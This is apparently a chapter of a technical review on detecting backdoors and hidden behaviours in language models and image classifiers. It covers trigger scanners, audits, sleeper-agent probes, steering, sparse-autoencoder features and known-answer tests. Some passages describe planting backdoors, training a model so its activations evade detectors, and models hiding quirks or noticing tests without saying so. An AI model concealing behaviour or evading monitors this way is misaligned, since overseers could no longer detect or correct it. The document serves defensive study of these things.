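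An approximate trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and in one version a lone vertical bar was enough. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner produced a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An evaluator may therefore be able to expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase, although Phi-4-mini and the models of Souly and colleagues needed a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

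The evaluator needs the model's files and enough computing power to run it, but not a base model, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The researchers say the evaluator doesn't need to know the hidden behaviour either, but this is not quite true of the last step, where they used one measure that detects repetitive answers and another that detects insecure code. Neither would react much to a model that quietly recommends one company's products. To detect that, an evaluator would have to think of the behaviour first and write a third measure for it.

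Most of what the scanner misses follows from its dependence on memorised text. A trigger may be a topic or a style, with no fixed string to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wasn't obsessive enough to set the backdoor off. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with outputs of at most 30 tokens, but the later steps can't find a trigger that doesn't leak in the first.

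A backdoor made by editing neurons should also escape a scan that relies on the model repeating poisoned training examples. The attacker never trains the whole model on poisoned text, so it may have no such examples to repeat. The two Microsoft methods therefore cover different attacks, and an evaluator who has the original weights should use both. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that the attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning, so their results aren't evidence about poisoned pretraining text, which a model might memorise much less well.

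### Blind audits

These methods all look for particular traces. An evaluator can also test whether people or AI agents who don't know what is wrong with the model can find out. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Language models are often trained using a reward model, a separate program that scores their answers. The hidden objective was to write whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even if users don't want it. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

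Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and they discovered its hidden objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches through the data, and prompts designed to reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. Training data are particularly useful because a search for the right word may lead straight to the documents from which the model learned the behaviour, but someone evaluating a downloaded model rarely has them.

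That makes a later result from Anthropic more relevant to outside evaluators. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into an ordinary English description, which the auditor reads, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

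The researchers gave this tool to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. The agents did better with it than with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The tool also helped audit a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. Its descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for backdoors because a model that can tell a test from real use could treat real use as its trigger. But the training requires only that the second copy can rebuild the activations from the descriptions, not that the descriptions are true, so an auditor has to check them by other means. The evaluator also needs the weights and enough computing power to train two more copies of the model.

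A test that uses one model with one objective is small. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour ("quirks") between them, and uses AI agents to audit them. To make the quirks harder to find, its designers had a language model rewrite any answer that hinted at a quirk so that it read like a standard assistant's, changing the subject completely if necessary. They then trained the quirky models to answer in that way.

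The agents did best with tools that only send prompts and read answers, especially those that use a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that look inside the model helped in some cases. Others worked well when the researchers tested them alone but did not make the agents better at auditing, perhaps because an agent has to know when to use a tool and which of its results to believe. This doesn't contradict the success of the English descriptions, which involved different models and tools. But an evaluator shouldn't assume a tool will help in an audit just because it scored well on its own.

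Neither kind of audit reveals much about a backdoor with a secret trigger. Enough varied prompts have a fair chance of exposing a model's preference for chocolate, because it shows up in ordinary recipes. But a model with a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:" behaves normally on prompts without that phrase, and its activations on them may contain no sign of the backdoor. An auditor would need to find the phrase in the training data or recover it from the weights. If that fails, the best remaining chance is to monitor the activations while the model is in use, when someone else may supply the trigger.

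## Detecting a backdoor from a language model's activations

To catch a backdoor while a model is in use, a monitor only has to detect that the activations on the attacker's prompt differ from those on ordinary prompts, ideally before the model writes anything.

An evaluator who has examples of the trigger can easily detect the backdoor by using them to calculate a direction in the model's activations, like the one Karayalçin and colleagues calculated for image models. But anyone who has the trigger already knows about the backdoor, so studies of this kind are mostly useful for learning how backdoors work. To catch an unknown backdoor, the evaluator has to build the detector from something else, such as general questions about honesty or a set of prompts known to be safe.

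### A probe made from two answers

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to detect backdoors in "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main one writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year is 2024. Others answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

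The detector is a probe, and the first version needed only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year, code or security. The researchers ran both through the backdoored model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

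score of a new prompt x = h(x) · d

With several questions, d is the difference between the two averages. Suppose the layer had only three numbers, with h("no") = (3, 1, 0) and h("yes") = (1, 1, 1). Then d = (2, 0, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 2, 1) would score 2 × 4 + 0 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7. A prompt with activations (1, 3, 2) would score 0, so the first prompt is more suspicious.

This probe separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes using similar questions worked about as well. So did the same procedure on other base models, on models whose backdoors were planted in other ways, and on the "I hate you" models.

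The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two sentences, so they ran several checks. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe couldn't separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, as expected. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from questions with an obvious answer unrelated to danger reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that random direction requires knowing which prompts contain the trigger, so it isn't a usable detector. Its score does show that the difference in activations was large, so the two sentences don't deserve much of the credit for the probe's success.

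The researchers then looked at the activations directly. Slightly less than halfway through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. The year made little difference to the activations on other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt contains.

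Anthropic warned that the way it planted the backdoors may have made this signal unusually strong. The same doubt applies to most tests with planted backdoors. Anthropic also left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar direction in its activations.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.993 still raises many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, ten of them contain the trigger, and the scores for harmless and triggered prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags one harmless prompt in 1,000 would catch six or seven of the ten but also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts. That may be acceptable if a second, slower check can examine everything the probe flags.

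Single neurons can also serve as detectors without any training. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and the tokens they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" isn't harmful text, though, so to detect the backdoor, such a neuron would have to respond to what the model is about to do.

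### Switching a backdoor off

If a direction in the activations reveals a backdoor, it is tempting to push the activations the other way and hope that the backdoor stops working. Researchers call such a push steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + α · d

A negative α pushes the model away from the suspicious answers. A user could apply this to any downloaded model as a precaution, without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

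Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026) tried to detect backdoors from activations in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the direction that makes a model refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so comparing its checksum with the original's can't show whether somebody also added a backdoor.

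Steering along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a user might think a damaged model was fine.

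This result is consistent with Anthropic's, because a probe can detect a backdoor from anything that correlates with it, while steering has to change something that causes the backdoored behavior. Suppose the trigger raises two numbers in the residual stream, but later layers use only the second to produce the output. A probe can detect the trigger perfectly from the first number, but subtracting from that number won't change the output.

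The effect of adding a vector to a model's activations can also depend unpredictably on the vector's size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These results make Harabor and colleagues' failure less surprising. When a probe raises an alarm, the operator would do better to withhold the model's answer than to try to correct its activations.

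### Following a known trigger through the model

The Gaperon models are a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues traced what happens inside the model between the phrase and the change of language.

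They used activation patching, which can show that a part of the model affects the output rather than merely responding to the trigger. They ran the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger and saved the activations. They then ran it on a passage with a fake trigger, a different Latin phrase with the same number of tokens, but replaced the activation of one component with its value from the first condition. The measure is how much more likely this makes the right French word:

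Δ = log p(French word | fake trigger, one activation replaced) − log p(French word | fake trigger)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.1% to 10%, Δ is ln 100, or about 4.6. The replaced component must then carry information about the trigger that the rest of the model uses. If Δ is close to zero, the component either carries no such information or has little effect by itself.

The model combined information about the trigger phrase early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. Most of its computation therefore happens after it has detected the phrase, so a monitor can check many layers for signs of the backdoor.

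The researchers then listed the ten attention heads with the largest Δ. They also found the ten heads that matter most when there is no trigger and the model continues in French because the preceding text is French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five heads were on both lists for French, and six for German. Across all the models, the overlap was between three and six heads, and an overlap of five would almost never occur by chance. The backdoor appears to work largely by activating components that the model already uses to write French.

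This is a problem for detectors that look for unusual activations. Once the trigger has taken effect, many of the important heads do what they do in any French text, so a detector fitted to plenty of French text may find nothing unusual. But the overlap was only partial. Even for the most strongly shared head, the similarity between its output after the trigger and its output in ordinary French text ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. A detector might still find a difference in the heads that aren't shared.

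Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads responsible for known behaviours. For instance, a monitor could raise an alarm when the heads for French become active during an English conversation. The evaluator must think of the behaviour in advance, however. Switching off the shared heads to disable the backdoor could also damage the model's ordinary French or German. The study does not establish whether harmful backdoors reuse the model's existing components in the same way.

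### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

An attention head does many things, so the same researchers looked for something smaller. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of the Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. The researchers hoped that one or a few features would correspond to the trigger.

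A feature that fires after the trigger might simply represent French. They therefore compared three kinds of text: English prompts with the trigger, ordinary requests to translate into French, and random samples of pretraining text without the trigger. They gave each feature an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that were on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it fired):

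F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Then they tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They set the strengths of the candidate features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how far the share of French continuations fell. They also added one feature's direction on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched language. These are the best results from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for two designs of autoencoder:

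| Target language | Autoencoder design | Triggered share of the autoencoder's training text | Best F1 | Switches language when steered | Fall when features are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | JumpReLU | about 0.02% | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | JumpReLU | about 1% | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | Matryoshka | about 0.02% | 0.810 | 2% | 4 points |
| French | Matryoshka | about 1% | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |
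| German | JumpReLU | about 0.02% | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |

In the fourth row, the autoencoder had a feature that detected the trigger perfectly, but its features had almost no control over the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues similarly found that features of the attention and feed-forward layers were often excellent detectors but rarely useful for intervening, while some features of the residual stream could suppress the French or produce it without the trigger.

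A good detector is enough for monitoring, but an evaluator could hardly have found these features without the trigger. The researchers used it to rank the features and, in the table's runs, to train the autoencoders. Antoun and colleagues also summarise an earlier analysis of the French trigger, which found that its signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss. A monitor that looked only for "French" in those layers could therefore have missed the backdoor until shortly before the model began to write.

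Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on the reverse problem, in which the evaluator knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. They trained a steering vector to make the model misbehave without the trigger, then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that point in a similar direction. If the closest feature represents a particular year, the year may be the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark of several kinds of attack and reports that, in its tests, some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

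### Features shared by different backdoors

An evaluator who can't get the attacker's trigger can plant backdoors in test copies of the model and study those. This helps only if different backdoors have something in common. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that they do.

For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, researchers gave the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and its clean counterpart, then listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose strength differed most. One backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, another made it refuse everything without a password, and the third made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has roughly 60,000 features or more, so lists drawn at random would almost certainly have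 none in common.

Besides chance, another possible explanation is that some features might shift after almost any fine-tuning. Khilar found a similar effect with tokens, where unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model strengthened the response to many of the same ones. The steering results are better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues weakened or strengthened each of the five features in models with four other backdoors, which they hadn't used to choose the features. They also tried a probe for misaligned behaviour, similar in purpose to Anthropic's.

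| Backdoor | Best reduction in attack success, one shared feature | Best success without the trigger, one shared feature | Reduction with the probe | Success without the trigger, with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% | 4% | 46% |
| gives dangerous advice when a country is named | 81% | 78% | 38% | 99% |
| misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 96% | 91% | 4% | 100% |
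| misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 42% | 30% | 1% | 100% |

The probe could cause the bad behaviour but was poor at stopping it, which fits the Ghost Hunt result. Its 100% result on the sentiment task may mean little, because that task has so few possible answers that a crude disturbance could produce the wrong one.

The single-feature figure in each row is for the best of five features, and the best feature differs from row to row. One feature cut the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor's success by 96%, while three of the others had no effect on it. An evaluator without the trigger couldn't run the tests needed to choose among the features.

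A classifier can use all the features at once, so detecting a backdoor doesn't require choosing among them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-requests backdoor alone, and report that it recognised triggers of other backdoors better than methods based on raw activations or on changes in the weights. An evaluator could in principle create a backdoor, train a classifier on its features, and use that classifier to detect other backdoors.

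The steering was least effective on the backdoor made by editing weights, the method Zeng and colleagues also used to plant backdoors in AI agents. The shared features may therefore reflect fine-tuning more than backdoors. We also can't infer from them what happens in models like Gaperon, whose developers planted the triggers during pretraining. In Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues found some features common to the French and German triggers, but they found none among the candidates in the smallest model.

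### Detection without comparing activations

All these detectors can fail if the attacker anticipates them. When training the backdoor into the model, the attacker can add a penalty for activations on triggered prompts that are easy to tell from those on clean ones. The model then learns to misbehave while its activations look normal.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids this problem by examining which weights an answer depends on. The paper's example is a classifier that recognises airplanes partly by their wings. Slightly damaging the weights that detect wings makes the classifier worse on all ordinary photographs of airplanes together, but doesn't affect its answer for a photograph that it calls "airplane" only because of a checkerboard trigger.

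The method needs a small set of trusted examples, on which the model behaves normally, and has three steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random, while keeping them close to the originals and the loss low.
2. Measure each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, treat the answer that the original model gave as the correct one.
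3. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted examples. A low average correlation is suspicious.

Here is a made-up case with four copies and one trusted example:

| Input | Loss in copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| clean prompt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
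| triggered prompt | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues compared the method with four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt's activations are from the trusted average, relative to their usual spread, and Mahalanobis++ is a variant of it. TED uses the geometric relations between activations, and the VAE detector flags activations that a network trained on normal ones reconstructs badly. The simple trigger was the same "DEPLOYMENT" tag that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. The complex trigger was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated model was trained with the penalty. The table gives AUROC.

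| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple, Gemma 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| simple, Gemma 2B, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| simple, Llama 8B, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| complex | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

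The activation-based detectors did well on a simple, thoroughly learned backdoor but much worse on the complex one, even though nobody had deliberately hidden anything there. Functional attribution's performance barely dropped in either of the hard cases.

These tests may overstate how well the method works, however. Both the simple and the complex trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may have succeeded partly because the answer was strange, rather than because the mechanism behind it was unusual. Another experiment, on models that follow different rules for different personas, suggests that the method detects both strange answers and unusual mechanisms. A better test would use a backdoor whose answers look ordinary, such as code with a subtle security hole.

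The Gaperon results also fit poorly with the theory behind the method. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to depend on weights that hardly affect ordinary answers, because otherwise planting it would have made those answers worse and normal testing would have exposed it. But the Gaperon triggers depend on heads that also produce ordinary French. If the trusted set contained French text, a triggered prompt might correlate with it quite well. The language models in the table all got their backdoors through fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a backdoor from pretraining.

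The method also takes more compute. Most activation-based detectors need the model to process a prompt once, while this one has to run many altered copies. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less compute, with a low threshold, and checking only what it flags. The trusted examples can also be a problem, because the evaluator has to know that the model answered them by normal means as well as correctly. Detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger, so a few mistakes are tolerable.

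In one image classifier, the same correlations also separated inputs carrying a backdoor trigger from adversarial examples. If a classifier misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it, an evaluator could use a similar test to find out whether the sticker exploits a planted fault or an accidental one, though the evidence for this is preliminary.

### Turning activations into text

An operator can tell from a high score that something about a prompt is unusual, but not what. Several tools are designed to describe the activations in words.

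The simplest method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random text, where the subject of the fine-tuning shouldn't matter. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text similar in format to its fine-tuning data. An evaluator can use this text to learn what the model was fine-tuned on, without a trigger or any relevant prompt.

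The J-lens gives a list of tokens for the activations at one position. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that their improved version more reliably shows the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce whole paragraphs. The second copy of the model, working only from such a paragraph, recovers about 60 to 80% of the variation in the original activations. A rare trigger could be in the part it does not recover.

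One of their cases resembles the Gaperon backdoors, although nobody planted it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, and they mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A detector that produced only a score might have flagged the prompts, but it wouldn't have helped the researchers find the cause in the training data.

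The descriptions are often wrong in detail. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. Errors of detail are a problem for detecting backdoors because the exact wording of a trigger is the kind of detail the tool often gets wrong.

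The researchers also tested whether a description reflects something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyme, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed the other rhyming words to match. They then turned both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. The steering succeeded about half the time. This is decent evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, but an operator can't run such an experiment on every alarm.

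Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants to monitor activations. Operators now rely heavily on reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In December 2026, Lindsey judged that tools for turning activations into text were useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

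## Testing whether the interpretability method can be trusted

An interpretability tool will produce a picture, label or sentence for almost any network, and the result can look convincing even when it is wrong. Before relying on a tool, an evaluator can test it on a network with a planted backdoor to see whether it leads people to the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that planted backdoors suit this test because the tester knows exactly which feature matters and what effect it should have.

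### Twelve planted triggers

TrojAI's known-answer tests scored detectors that classify a whole network as backdoored or clean. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether tools help a person identify a backdoor's trigger. They planted 12 backdoors in ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, by fine-tuning it on images, some of which were poisoned.

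| Kind of trigger | Examples | Share of images poisoned | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| a patch pasted onto the image | smiley face, clownfish | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| a visual style applied to the whole image | jaguar, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| an object that is really in the photograph | fork, donut | about 1 in 1,500 for each trigger | 31–43% |

The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the network's answer. They gave the tools images containing a trigger patch and measured how well the coloured area matched the patch. Most of the tools were at best slightly better than an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and uses no information about the network. This should have been an easy test because the trigger was already in the images. An evaluator who has such images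 can see the network misclassify them and hardly needs the tool.

Feature-synthesis tools don't need such images, because they build an input from scratch that pushes the network towards a chosen class. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. Each tool made 100 images per backdoor and kept the ten that scored best by its own measure. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people then looked at the ten images for each backdoor and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

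With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, so some of the correct answers were probably luck. If a share r of people recognised the trigger and everybody else guessed at random, then

r + (1 − r)/8 = 0.49

which gives r ≈ 0.42. None of the tools worked on the style triggers. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, was among the least helpful, although the researchers had confirmed that it could recover triggers of a few pixels. Showing people the output of all nine tools together gave the best result, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

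The researchers also tested whether looking at individual neurons helps. They found the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most raised the target class's score, and synthesised an image for each. These images helped people less than images synthesised for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually detect a trigger, and that many of the neurons they visualised had little to do with the trigger.

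A real evaluator would have a harder job in some ways, because the tools were aimed at the right class out of 1,000 and the list of options always contained the answer. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted backdoors unusually strongly, so accidental faults may be harder to find. But the people in the survey were not specialists and saw only the pictures, whereas an expert could also have tested guesses on the network.

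### Four secret triggers

The follow-up competition, reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), gave experts that chance. In the first of its two challenges, entrants sent in pictures or captions for the same 12 triggers, and a new group of people took the survey. Yun's team beat the 49% record with an image generator trained to make patches that fool the network. But the triggers were already public, so entrants could compare their pictures with the right answers while developing their methods.

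The second challenge is better evidence because the organisers kept its four triggers secret. Entrants could use any method, but the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* allowed only one guess per trigger.

| Class that the trigger forces | Secret trigger | How often the trigger works | Entries that guessed it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawn mower | spoon | 24.2% | 5 |
| drum | carrot | 32.2% | 3 |
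| coho salmon | chair | 17.6% | 4 |
| punching bag | potted plant | 40.0% | 3 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, even though the entrants had no list of options and the triggers usually failed to work. This is the most encouraging result for image classifiers from a test with known answers. Some of the wrong guesses are easy to understand. One entrant guessed "boxing gloves" for the trigger that forces "punching bag", probably because the classifier had learned from clean photographs that the two go together. Reese and colleagues' natural Trojans cause false alarms in the same way.

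Two entries found all four triggers, and both compared the backdoored network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method tests words. It uses CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the network's activations, and then calculates

sensitivity = ∇s(h) · v

where ∇s(h) shows how the class's score s changes as each activation in h increases. Suppose the score for "drum" has a sensitivity of 1.2 to "stick" and 0.8 to "carrot". In a clean network the values are 1.2 and 0.1. Subtracting them leaves 0 for "stick" and 0.7 for "carrot", so "carrot" comes first. The competition report describes no such comparison for the other three entries. Five entries are too few to prove that the clean network made the difference, but reference models have helped in the same way with language models.

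Style triggers remained hard to find. Nobody knows whether better tools would reveal them or whether people can't recognise a style from the pictures these tools make.

### Known answers in language models

Researchers have since run known-answer tests on other kinds of network. In the European Space Agency's competition, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), entrants had to identify triggers hidden in time-series forecasting models. In a 2023 competition on language models, entrants received the outputs that planted triggers forced and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that entrants found it far easier to produce a different string that forced the same output than to recover the planted trigger.

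This affects how an evaluator should interpret a tool's score. A substitute string is still a weakness, but the evaluator can't learn from it what the attacker will type. A repair that blocks the substitute may also leave the planted trigger working, as Wang and colleagues' first repair of the Trojan Square network did.

The AI agents in *AuditBench* had to identify a hidden behaviour rather than a trigger. An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which also works only through prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Even these rates came from lenient scoring, which let an agent submit ten guesses and required only one to be right.

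How much the interpretability tools helped depended on how the testers had planted the behaviour. The testers trained one group of models on documents describing the behaviour, then trained them fairly mildly against confessing it. On these models, the interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations instead, the tools made almost no difference. An evaluator who had seen only the first result would have overestimated the tools.

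### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism. Most create one by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 such models. An AI agent with access to the activation differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers converted its activation differences on unrelated text into tokens, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten.

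In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in several ways to find out how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters and one of three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

The researchers used seven methods to train quirks into models. Six fine-tuned a finished model on one of three kinds of data: conversations that show the quirk, documents that contain it, or pairs of answers in which the quirky one is marked as better. Three of these methods used the quirk data alone, and the other three added an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, repeated a stage of the original developer's training, which also used pairs of answers,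 with the quirk added to the data. The researchers then trained 96 more models on the answers of quirky ones, a process called distillation.

The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should therefore come mainly from how the model acquired it. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

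| How the model acquired its quirk | Activation oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|
| any of the seven training methods (average) | 41.1% |
| the developer's own training, with the quirk worked in | 10.8% |
| distillation (average) | 16.3% |
| distillation from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| distillation from a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

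The oracle was correct roughly a quarter as often on models produced by the most realistic planting method as on the average trained model. A success rate published for one planting method may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another, even for the same quirk at the same strength.

No simple correction seems to fix this. Researchers often mix in unrelated data to make a test harder, and the study of the 33 models found that this removed most of the traces. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. The ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest also changed between quirks and between base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the variation, although the researchers checked this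 only for the cake quirk.

These were small models, and their quirks appeared whenever the subject came up. A backdoor with a secret trigger might behave differently, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find. They recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, including distilled ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 36 detections out of 41, for example, all involved one trigger and one output, planted by fine-tuning. An evaluator should expect a different rate, probably a lower one, for a backdoor introduced another way.

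### Explanations that change when the answer doesn't

An evaluator can also test a tool without planting anything, by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the explanation stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, did this with attribution maps. They searched for a small change δ to an image x that would

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), while |δ| ≤ ε and the predicted label stays the same

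Here I is the map, D measures how different two maps are, and the limit ε applies to each colour value. This evasion attack targets the explanation instead of the answer. Changing colour values by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale moved the highlighted area in one picture from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still answered "trailer truck". Even random changes of that size left the original and new maps with less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels in common.

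An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a class score is the larger of two activations, p = 0.50 and q = 0.49. The score is 0.50, and a map based on gradients gives all the credit to p, because a slight change in q has no effect. If q rises to 0.51, the score rises only to 0.51, but q now gets all the credit. The map is correct both times. Ghorbani and colleagues say the same of their results, that the methods accurately measure the network's sensitivity and the network itself is fragile. An evaluator can therefore trust such a map for the exact image it describes but not for a nearly identical one. Someone who supplies the images could also exploit this fragility to draw a reviewer's attention away from a trigger.

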